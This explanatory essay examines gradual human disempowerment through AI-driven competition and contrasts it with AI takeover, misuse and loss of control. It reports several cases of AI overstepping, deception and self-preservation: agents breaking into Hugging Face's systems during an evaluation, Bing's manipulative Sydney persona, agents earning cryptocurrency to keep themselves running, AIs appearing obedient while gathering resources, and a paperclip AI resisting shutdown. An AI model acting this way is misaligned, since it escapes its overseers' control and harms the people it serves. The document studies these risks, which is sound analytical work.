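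Another danger is that one winner gains control over the rest. Davidson imagines the United States producing 99 percent of the world's output, and lists "a single point of failure" among the risks. If its political system failed, no independent country would be strong enough to offer an alternative. A world of many strong states has its own dangers, including war and pressure to hand power to AI too quickly.

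In the remaining route, a state that expects to lose attacks before it is too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why it might. A country close to building superintelligence could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals have reason to act in either case, and waiting makes them weaker. States have reasoned this way before, as when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

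Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to begin by spying and then covertly sabotage the AI's training. If that failed, rivals could move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The authors hope the threat will be enough to deter any state from bidding for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project first. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

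In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or know reliably how far the other had got. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a mistake could start a war. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so that no single moment brings total defeat. He recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and he favours heavy investment in the ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

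Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, had already answered earlier criticism of this kind. They argue that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also think a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. But they concede that a nuclear-armed state that has been outcompeted in AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

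Sabotage may also stop working as a substitute for war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. If defences improved beyond that, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

It is unclear how likely any of this is. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied when states might attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. According to the abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of the same study, the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and an attack is more likely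 when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent another state's. If so, the leading state may be more likely to attack than the one falling behind.

Beliefs about the race could matter as much as the race itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Leaders who accepted Mazarr's gradual view would presumably become more patient.

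A missile strike on a data centre would not end humanity's prospects, but a resulting nuclear war might. A state being outcompeted is therefore best described as a possible existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. A small unarmed country that loses its influence adds very little risk this way, while a nuclear power that expects to lose everything could add a good deal.

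### Two errors about winners and losers

The number of firms or countries that lose out does not by itself show that humans have lost control of the future, because what the losers give up may go to other humans. Suppose Davidson's extreme case comes true, and the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output. Nearly every other country would have lost most of its share, and about 96 percent of people would live in countries that fell behind. But Americans might still own the companies, run the government and decide what the AI does. That would be an extraordinary concentration of power, and it could turn out terribly, but humans would still hold that power.

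Humanity can lose even when a human-owned firm wins every contest. The competitor that defeats Hammer Co. has human owners, so their gain seems to balance the loss. But those owners may have won by letting AI set the prices, choose the suppliers and plan the next factory. If every surviving firm does the same, people will make fewer and fewer of the decisions.

A contest can also end without a human winner. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes three possible outcomes of a race for superintelligence: a country wins, people lose control of the AI, or a major war breaks out.

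The fear of losing makes these endings more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They worry that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Each government would be trying to avoid being outcompeted, yet the victory might go "not to any state, but to the AIs themselves".

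Both errors come from counting winners and losers without asking who ends up with what the losers had. Hammer Co.'s customers went to a firm with human owners, and a conquered country's land usually goes to another country's people. The answer is different if decisions pass to AI systems that no person can overrule, or if AI-run businesses keep the land and income for their own use, but one firm or state can lose without either of these happening.

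## How competition could take power from people everywhere

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people everywhere could lose control of their future even if no country conquers the others and every company keeps its human shareholders. In their view, laws and votes are only part of what protects ordinary people. The rest comes from being useful, because employers and governments cannot function without workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Their argument makes six claims:

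1. Systems such as the economy and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
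4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several fail together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps unable to survive.

The staff at Hammer Co. could deliberately influence the owner by going on strike, but they have some influence even if they never organise. The owner has to pay them enough to live on and keep the forge safe enough that they come back the next day, because otherwise nobody will make the hammers.

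Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because every society has had it. History partly supports this view. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but all of them still needed people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the conclusion but points out that many dictatorships have treated people badly while depending on them, so being useful has apparently given people little protection.

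The third claim is the hardest to establish, and pensioners look like a counterexample. Most of them no longer work, yet in rich countries governments pay them pensions and politicians compete for their support. Pensioners have votes and savings, but they also have working children who would object if the pensions stopped. In a country made up entirely of pensioners, people would still have votes and savings, but nobody could bring the government to a halt by refusing to work. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about whether votes and property alone would be enough to protect people, which has not yet been tested in any country.

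### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national output has gone to pay for labour. People's wages therefore pay for much of what they buy. If AI does the work instead of people, the money stops going mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want unless workers get an income from somewhere else.

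Wages might rise before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations. In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to nothing by a fixed date. While people remain essential to some tasks, cheap machines doing the other tasks make the human ones more valuable. Later, too many displaced workers compete for too few tasks, and wages collapse before the last task is automated. Since wages could rise in this scenario as well as in an optimistic one, rising wages would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

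The early period could last a long time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that still need people "weak links". A computer can solve a huge set of equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving. Growth accelerates only when the vast majority of weak links are gone. Physical work may take longest to automate, since robots are cost-competitive for just 0.3 percent of job tasks, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026).

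Employers have reasons to automate beyond the quality of the work. They must pay human staff at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, while AI systems come with few equivalent costs. AI can also begin to displace people before it can do their jobs. If a firm expects AI to do a job in five years, it has less reason to train anyone for it now, and a student has less reason to learn it. Fewer skilled people then enter the profession, which increases the need to switch to AI.

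In a related model from *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), workers learn in junior jobs and earn more in senior ones. Automating the junior jobs removes the early pay, so fewer people pursue careers that require experience. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the juniors, the loss of experienced workers outweighs the saving and the economy produces less in the long run. The transition is still efficient in the economist's sense that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Later generations can end up with a poorer economy even if each firm and worker chose sensibly.

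A stronger claim is that nearly all income would stop going to labour. *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2021) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this: machines can produce more machines, some households are patient enough to keep saving, and spending patterns settle down as people get richer. The last condition matters because displaced workers could otherwise keep moving into whichever trades customers spend more and more on, such as care or live music.

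Even then, workers might not be poor, because a tiny share of a much larger economy can be more than they earn today. A falling labour share therefore points towards the prosperous but powerless population, and is not enough on its own to price people out of necessities.

People could also lose influence as buyers and managers. Companies are likely to let AI choose staff, suppliers and investments, and households already buy what recommendation systems show them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human supervisors could keep up with so many fast and complicated decisions. AI workers may also be less likely than people to refuse harmful work. A lender that profits from confusing its borrowers currently needs employees to write the confusing contracts, and some will quit or talk to a journalist, but an AI system might do neither.

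### The state

Governments have usually had to offer people something in return for taxes, soldiers and skilled work. Kulveit and colleagues take this idea from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they depended on them. A government that needs educated workers builds schools, and one that needs a motivated army may have to extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies within about two generations.

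AI could weaken this bargain in several ways. If most tax revenue comes from AI businesses, the government loses little revenue when citizens are badly educated or out of work. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, so rulers have had to avoid antagonising them and the communities they come from. Automated forces would remove much of that restraint, and automated surveillance could let rulers stop a protest before it began. Judges and officials have also had some discretion in applying the law. If AI drafts and interprets the law, the law may become so complex that a citizen needs another AI system to understand it.

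Governments would have respectable reasons to make these changes. AI officials can work at night, apply rules consistently and refuse bribes, and they do not build a personal following that threatens the leadership. A government that didn't use them might fall behind rivals that did. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, concludes that under competition between states "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

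For a while, crime and petty corruption could fall, and services could improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

Mowshowitz thinks this account overstates the importance of taxes, since people who pay little or no income tax still have political influence. In his view, ordinary people have some power because they can strike, rebel or not turn up for work. If he is right, a government could keep taxing its citizens heavily and still stop listening to them once it no longer needed their labour or feared their resistance. Reforms that preserved the tax base would then protect people less than Kulveit and colleagues imply.

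### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from rents, such as oil revenue, rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them "rentier states". These governments can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that oil revenue lets governments tax little and spend generously, which reduces the pressure for accountability, and that it pays for internal security forces. He also proposed that an economy built on oil may fail to create the educated, specialised workforce that tends to demand political rights.

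Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, and some might have been dictatorships anyway. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, some starting in 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general, they did not, and some results pointed the other way. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to hinder democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took control of profits that had gone to foreign companies. If so, the longer record combines years before and after the effect began.

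That reply suggests that who owns AI matters. A government that owns the most profitable AI systems would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. A government that taxes many private AI companies might be more constrained, though perhaps by the companies rather than its citizens.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) extend the comparison to every country in *The Intelligence Curse*. Powerful people and institutions invest in schools, health and infrastructure partly because a productive population makes them richer. If they can earn more by investing in AI, that reason disappears, and they may neglect the population much as some oil states have. Drago and Laine do not think this is inevitable. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

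Oil states are an imperfect guide, and the comparison could understate or overstate the risk. They still need human soldiers and officials, often in large numbers, so a state run by AI could depend on its people far less than any oil state has. But a few thousand workers can produce a great deal of oil in one region, whereas AI may spread through the whole economy and be harder for a ruler to monopolise. Citizens can also live well without having much say in government. Those of Kuwait and Qatar are well off by world standards and receive generous public benefits. If the oil evidence is sound, it is stronger evidence for a future in which people are prosperous but powerless than for one in which they cannot afford food.

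### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They compare the spread of ideas to biological evolution. A recipe survives because people cook it and teach it to others, and it spreads better if it feeds them well. Harmful ideas can spread too, but a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves, a creed could keep spreading even after ruining its human followers.

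AI could also speed up the process. A company or political movement can test far more versions of a message if AI writes them, and may find ones that exploit human weaknesses unusually well. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and crude propaganda, and they might have less time to adapt to these messages. People also have good reasons to let AI into their lives. Most people don't have a friend with unlimited patience, and an AI companion can seem like one. Once enough conversation and entertainment passes through AI systems, anyone who avoids them misses out.

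One early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, could slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, but the persona survived partly because models reproduce it easily.

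In a milder future, human culture as a whole might resemble many Indigenous cultures in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, and different peoples are in closer contact, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture could likewise flourish while AI produced most books, films and arguments.

The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to assess, because culture shapes what people want. Economists can measure changes in wages and tax receipts, but when someone prefers an AI companion to human friends, it is hard to tell whether they have lost something important or just found better company.

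### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues accept that if companies stop serving people, the government may step in or public opinion may turn against the companies. But they point out that companies can also influence the government and public opinion. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. An AI company would have similar reasons to fight rules that cut its profits, and the richer it became, the more it could spend on fighting them.

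Redistribution is the obvious remedy for lost wages, but according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, it would shift the burden of protecting people onto the state. Suppose the government taxes AI businesses to fund monthly payments to the former staff of Hammer Co. These people now depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. If it later ignores them, they have nothing they can threaten to withhold, while it can threaten to stop the payments. Their income is safe only as long as the government remains willing to pay, even as it needs them less and less.

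Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content, but it would need the power to decide what they may read and watch. Giving voters more direct control would make it harder for officials to ignore them, but it would also give AI-generated culture more influence over policy by shaping what voters want.

Redistribution could still work, but the payments would be only as secure as the political system behind them, as is true of state pensions. The form of redistribution would also matter, because a government can cancel a monthly payment more easily than it can confiscate shares that every citizen owns outright, though governments have confiscated shares before.

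### Selection without a villain

The prisoner's dilemma explains why each competitor might adopt AI even though all would prefer not to. Even if some owners refuse on principle, their share of the economy will keep shrinking over many rounds of competition if refusing is expensive.

The best-known story of this kind is Critch's production web, in which automated companies trade more and more with one another. According to Critch and Russell (2023) in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, these companies prefer automated partners because deals with them close sooner. For example, an automated mine might sell metal to an automated chip factory, which sells chips to a data centre, which sells planning services to the mine. At first, people buy much of what these companies make. As trade among the companies grows, human customers matter less, until the loop can run without them.

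At that point, the companies don't need people as workers or customers, so if the mine poisons a river, it loses no staff or sales. Critch and Russell's version ends as badly as the original, but the loop alone is not enough to cause the harm. The mine presumably still has shareholders who need clean water and a government that could fine it. For the harm to occur, both must have lost control of the mine or stopped trying to control it.

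Dan Hendrycks (2023) made a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection can occur without genes or living things if competitors differ from one another, their traits carry over from one generation to the next, and those traits affect how well they succeed. Firms could meet these conditions. Some delegate more to AI than others, they copy one another's successful methods, and those that delegate more may grow faster. Delegation would then spread even if nobody thought it was good for humanity.

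The process could stop if one of these conditions failed. If a law made every hammer maker keep human managers, the firms would no longer differ in that respect. Delegation would no longer lead to success if customers distrusted AI-run firms enough to avoid them. Selection also needs time and enough competitors, so it might have little effect on a monopoly or on a market where one early decision settles the outcome.

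Hendrycks went further and argued that selection would probably favour selfish AI systems, those that spread at the expense of others, including people. This is less certain than the spread of delegation, because companies choose which AI systems to copy and would normally prefer obedient ones, much as people bred dogs to be tame. His conclusion is more plausible if AI systems increasingly do the choosing, or if a system can look obedient while it gathers resources for itself.

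A small difference in growth is enough to shift power. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups start with equal wealth. One lets AI run its investments, and its wealth grows by 20 percent a year. The other insists on human managers and grows by 5 percent. After t years, the slower group's share of the total is:

1 / (1 + (1.20 / 1.05)^t)

| Years | Slower group's wealth (start = 1) | Faster group's wealth (start = 1) | Slower group's share |
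|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 6.19 | 21% |
| 20 | 2.65 | 38.3 | 6.5% |
| 40 | 7.04 | 1,470 | 0.5% |

After 20 years, the slower group is about 2.65 times as rich as it was, and its members may feel that things have gone well. But their share of all wealth has fallen from half to about 6.5 percent, so the faster group can now outbid them for almost anything.

How much this hurts them depends on what they want to buy. It hurts more if they want land, whose supply can barely grow, than if they want goods like hammers, which factories can make more of. Total wealth in the example has grown to about 20.5 times its starting level. If land prices rose by the same factor, the slower group could afford only about 13 percent as much land as at the start, despite being 2.65 times richer. A comfortable population could lose access to necessities this way. It might not happen, because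 AI businesses may not want the land that people live on, and better farming could make food cheaper even as fields became more expensive.

This result depends entirely on the two groups growing at different rates. If the slower group bought shares in the faster group's investments, both could grow at the same rate and each would keep its 50 percent. The calculation therefore shows only how quickly a lasting difference in returns adds up, not whether AI will disempower people.

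### Would people still have work?

Many economists doubt that machines can make human labour worthless. One reason is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This holds because time spent on one task cannot be spent on another.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 letters an hour and a person can write one. If computing power is so scarce that the system could earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines instead, each letter it writes costs $10 in lost earnings, so it makes sense to pay a person up to $10 an hour to write letters. But if anyone can run another copy of the system for $2 an hour, each letter costs two cents, and no employer will pay a person more than two cents an hour to write them. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but whether the wage is enough to live on depends on how scarce computing power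 is and on what food and housing cost.

The standard warning is the decline of horses, from about 25 million working a century ago to fewer than 7 million remaining, according to Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* Horses still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling, but they were no longer worth the cost of keeping. People, unlike horses, can vote and own property, but Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2018 that this might not be enough to protect them. If AI both replaced human labour and multiplied quickly, necessities could become unaffordable, and people might become too weak to defend their property rights.

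Another reply is that people will always invent new kinds of work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) built a well-known model on this idea in *The Race between Man and Machine*. In the model, machines take over old tasks but only people can create new ones, so demand for human labour never runs out. Kotlikoff objects that AI already helps to invent new products, including drugs, and that few people can do so themselves. If he is right, the assumption that keeps people employed in the model no longer holds. Acemoglu expects AI to have only a modest effect on the world economy in the near term. If so, the assumption may hold for some time.

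### Would people own the machines?

Even without jobs, people could live on what they own. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed in his response to Kulveit and colleagues that people will own, and therefore control, every AI system. If people own all the mines, chip factories and data centres, they also receive the profits, and the economy presumably still makes what those owners want.

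Beren Millidge (2025) answered this argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. The English landed aristocracy was very powerful when the industrial revolution began, but it lost power to entrepreneurs because the new wealth came from industry. People who own houses and ordinary shares might lose power in the same way if AI businesses grow much faster than the rest of the economy.

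The aristocrats' example is good evidence that existing owners can lose their position, but not that human ownership as such can disappear. The aristocrats lost to other people, and many of them stayed rich for generations. They could also buy shares in mines and railways, and some did. Today's savers can do the same with AI companies, at least while those companies sell shares to the public.

Mowshowitz thinks the more serious problem is that owners can lose control of what they own, because those who check every decision will lose to those who let their AI systems act alone. He considers this an unstated seventh claim of the 2025 paper. The shareholders of the automated mine might then receive large dividends but be unable to say what the mine is doing, or to change it without ruining it. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. A court could refuse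 to recognise an AI owner, but Mowshowitz expects many people would agree to sign on its behalf.

Ownership also protects only the people who own something. If a few thousand people own nearly all the AI systems and still control them, the result is power concentration rather than a loss of human control.

### When the young cannot afford to save

An economy can also make future generations poorer while people own every machine in it. *Robots Are Us*, a simulation by Kotlikoff, Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes how. People in the model live for two periods, working when young and living off their savings when old, and they leave nothing to their children. Some are high-tech workers who write software, and the others do work that depends on empathy and personal contact. New code adds to the existing stock, and businesses combine code with physical capital, such as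 buildings and machinery, to produce goods.

Now suppose code starts to last longer. Programmers earn more at first, because each line they write will be useful for years. They save more, so there is more capital, and the economy booms. But old code accumulates, and soon the young are competing with programs that are still in use after the people who wrote them have retired or died. Their wages fall and they save less. Since the old spend everything they have, the next generation has less capital to work with, and in some versions of the model everyone is eventually worse off than if code had never started to last longer.

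A simpler calculation, again with invented figures, shows how better technology can lead to lower output. Output is proportional to the square root of the product of capital and code. With 30 units of capital and one unit of code, the economy produces 100. The young earn 60 percent of this and save half of what they earn, which replaces the 30 units of capital. Then code increases by 50 percent and output rises to about 122. But if the young now earn only 30 percent of output and still save half, they leave the next generation about 18 units of capital. That generation produces about 96, and output keeps falling until it settles at 75, which is 25 percent below where it started.

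The result depends heavily on the assumption that the old spend everything. If the owners of the old code saved their profits or left them to their children, capital would not have to shrink. Kotlikoff thinks it is unrealistic to expect older people to provide for later generations, and points to the debts and environmental damage they are leaving. But many people do leave property to their children, and very rich owners are unlikely to spend all their wealth. Kotlikoff says journals repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural.

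Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) studied a related model in *Robots*. They found that better robots are more likely to hurt young workers and later generations when people save little and when goods made by robots are close substitutes for goods made by people. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots made later generations worse off, while large ones made them better off. Asriyan and colleagues also found that the harm comes from automation with small cost savings. More powerful AI might therefore cause less of this kind of harm.

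These models differ from the production web in how people's poverty affects production. Kotlikoff worries that people will be too poor to buy or invest, and that production will fall as a result. In the production web, companies buy from one another, so production can keep growing after people can no longer afford much of it. The population priced out of necessities while the economy is rich therefore fits the production web better than *Robots Are Us*, which describes a poorer economy that still belongs to people.

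### Could people share the gains?

Economists who expect AI to make society richer have a strong point. If people and machines can do more in less time, society can consume more or work less. Kapanadze (2026) makes this argument in *Robotize this*, against a book that predicts a catastrophe in the labour market. An economy that no longer needs human labour could probably afford to support everyone. Even in models where automation makes later generations poorer, Sachs and colleagues found that redistribution between generations could let all of them benefit.

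Collecting the money may be harder. Mowshowitz favours taxing AI revenue at some point, but asks how a tax office would identify it when nearly all income depends on AI and people act on AI advice. Businesses could also move to countries with lower taxes and fewer rules. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then be in the countries where people had the least influence. A tax agreed by most large countries would reduce this problem, as it would for any other business that can move.

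Redistribution does much more to prevent people from being priced out of necessities than to prevent them from becoming prosperous but powerless. People can be priced out only if they lose their wages, own too little to live on and receive too little help from the government. All three failures must happen at once, although Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect them to be connected. Fewer failures are needed for people to become prosperous but powerless, because government payments can cover everything they need while AI systems go on making most of the decisions.

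## Telling it apart from AI takeover and misuse

Competition is not the only way people could end up prosperous but powerless. An AI system that seized power might keep everyone comfortable because doing so would take few of its resources, and a dictator with obedient AI systems might do the same to stay popular. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this outcome without tying it to one cause. People remain numerous and well off, but they have permanently lost any realistic way to set important goals, challenge decisions or revise the arrangements that govern AI. An observer could not tell from the outcome alone whether competition, an AI takeover or misuse had caused it.

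The cause determines which precautions would help. Safety tests might catch a treacherous AI before its release, and police might catch a terrorist. Neither would have saved Hammer Co., because its competitor broke no law and the robots worked as advertised.

### Four questions

Four questions help to separate gradual disempowerment from the other dangers:

1. Does any AI act against its instructions?
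2. Does any person intend the harm?
3. Is there a moment of seizure, when someone or something takes control?
4. Would removing the rogue AI or the culprit stop the process?

In a pure case of gradual disempowerment, the answer to all four is no.

| Question | AI takeover | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does any AI act against its instructions? | Yes. | No, it does what the culprit asks. | No, it obeys a small group. | No. |
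| Does any person intend the harm? | Usually not. | Yes. | Someone intends to gain control, perhaps without wanting to hurt anyone. | No. |
| Is there a moment of seizure? | Usually, though people may notice it late. | Rarely, since an attacker can do harm without taking control. | Yes in a coup, but not if wealth simply piles up. | No. |
| Would removing the rogue AI or the culprit stop it? | Yes, if people act in time. | Usually, if people act before the attack. | Often, unless someone else can take over the same AI systems. | No, because a competitor fills the gap. |

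The fourth question is the most useful. Suppose a court shuts down the AI system that runs Hammer Co.'s competitor. The customers move to another AI-run firm, and the old staff still have no jobs. By contrast, if engineers switch off a rogue AI while it is still preparing to seize power, they prevent that takeover.

"Instructions" means those of whoever is using the system. A terrorist might trick an AI into breaking its developer's rules, but the AI would still be doing what the terrorist asked. To "intend" harm means to aim at it, not just to foresee it. A factory owner who buys robots may know that the staff will suffer, but would happily keep them if they cost no more than the robots.

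The questions identify causes but don't measure how much harm results. For the outcompeted firm, all four answers are no, yet humanity keeps its future. For the outcompeted state, all four are no if its rivals sell better goods, but not if a rival's generals use AI to conquer it. Either population case could get any set of answers, depending on how people lost their influence or income.

Some cases fall between these categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to projects such as Conway and Moltbook, which show that agents can pursue goals with little supervision and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Someone might deliberately release such an agent without meaning any harm, and nobody might be able to stop it even though it was following its instructions. If removing that one agent would end the trouble, the case looks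 more like a contained loss of control than gradual disempowerment. It would look more like gradual disempowerment if thousands of businesses had come to rely on such agents, because removing one would then achieve very little.

The first question may also be impossible to answer with confidence. An AI system that seeks influence for itself has reason to look obedient, so a takeover could be in its early stages even when the answer to all four questions appears to be no.

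### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a real incident that contrasts with gradual disempowerment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was working with Hugging Face to address the incident.

Here the answer to the first question is yes, because the agents went beyond what OpenAI had allowed. No person seems to have intended the harm. There was an identifiable break-in, though not a seizure of power over society, and stopping those agents would have stopped the attack. The breach was therefore a loss of control, but it was not gradual disempowerment, because it did not reduce any company's or ministry's need for human staff.

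*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists the breach among recent high-profile loss-of-control incidents. Whether it counts as loss of control depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a fairly loose definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The breach fits this definition well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The breach probably doesn't meet this stricter definition, since it was a single incident during a test and the two companies were soon working together to address it.

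### Active and passive loss of control

Gradual disempowerment may be a kind of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished active from passive loss of control. In the active version, AI systems undermine human control, either because someone designed or instructed them to or because the behaviour arose unintentionally. In the passive version, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee meaningfully, or that they have no incentive to oversee. The report noted that researchers had given the most attention to active, unintentional loss of control.

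The 2026 edition keeps the distinction, but only in a footnote. Its section on loss of control covers active cases, while some similar passive scenarios appear under risks to human autonomy. This choice affects which evidence counts. For active loss of control, the edition considers whether AI systems can undermine control, whether they tend to do so, and whether their setting gives them the opportunity. Passive loss of control doesn't require the harmful tendency. If a laboratory showed that a system never deceives its users or resists being switched off, firms would have more reason to hand decisions to it.

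Other writers define loss of control more broadly. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* includes "passively ceding control" in its definition and names gradual disempowerment as one way humans could lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues also count the erosion of control through competition as a form of loss of control, alongside cases in which someone deliberately unleashes a powerful system or automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards. They expect the erosion to happen through many decisions that each look sensible because they save time or money.

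*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that Kulveit and colleagues do not present their scenario as "AI loss of control". The two ideas are similar, but passive loss of control is mainly about oversight, while gradual disempowerment is also about bargaining power. Someone who has lost their job may understand how the AI at the benefits office reaches its decisions, but still be unable to change them if the government no longer needs their work, taxes or consent.

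*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also summarises three ways in which, according to Bales (2024), an AI takeover could disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they weaken people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Bales was writing about takeover, but these terms also describe the two population cases quite well. The prosperous population is disenfranchised but can still buy what it wants, while the population priced out of necessities is both disenfranchised and incapacitated. So someone could accept that gradual disempowerment and takeover have the same result and still find it useful to separate them by cause.

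### Decisive and accumulative risk

The distinction between active and passive concerns what the AI does, while Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes risks by how the harm builds up. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which kills people so that they can't switch it off and uses everything it can reach as raw material. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

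Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI assistants and connected devices are everywhere, and fake images and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities, and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems handle even their own maintenance.

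None of these problems needs to be an existential catastrophe on its own. The danger comes from the connections between them. For example, a government may increase surveillance, citizens may resist, and the government may respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democracy further. Kasirzadeh compares such processes to a trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets, and to a glass that shatters under rising pressure. The final shock in such a process can be fairly small.

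This resembles gradual disempowerment, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the two accounts together. But Kasirzadeh's version ends in a collapse, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' version institutions could keep running smoothly, perhaps more smoothly than today, while serving people less and less. The prosperous but powerless population could live like this for centuries without a collapse. Either process could produce the population priced out of necessities. People might go hungry because production had broken down, or because AI-run businesses were producing more than ever and had outbid them for land.

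Several people in Kasirzadeh's scenario intend harm, including criminals and people who make biological weapons, but arresting any one of them would not prevent the collapse because the other problems would continue to weaken society. The final shock may happen at a definite time, but nobody has to seize power.

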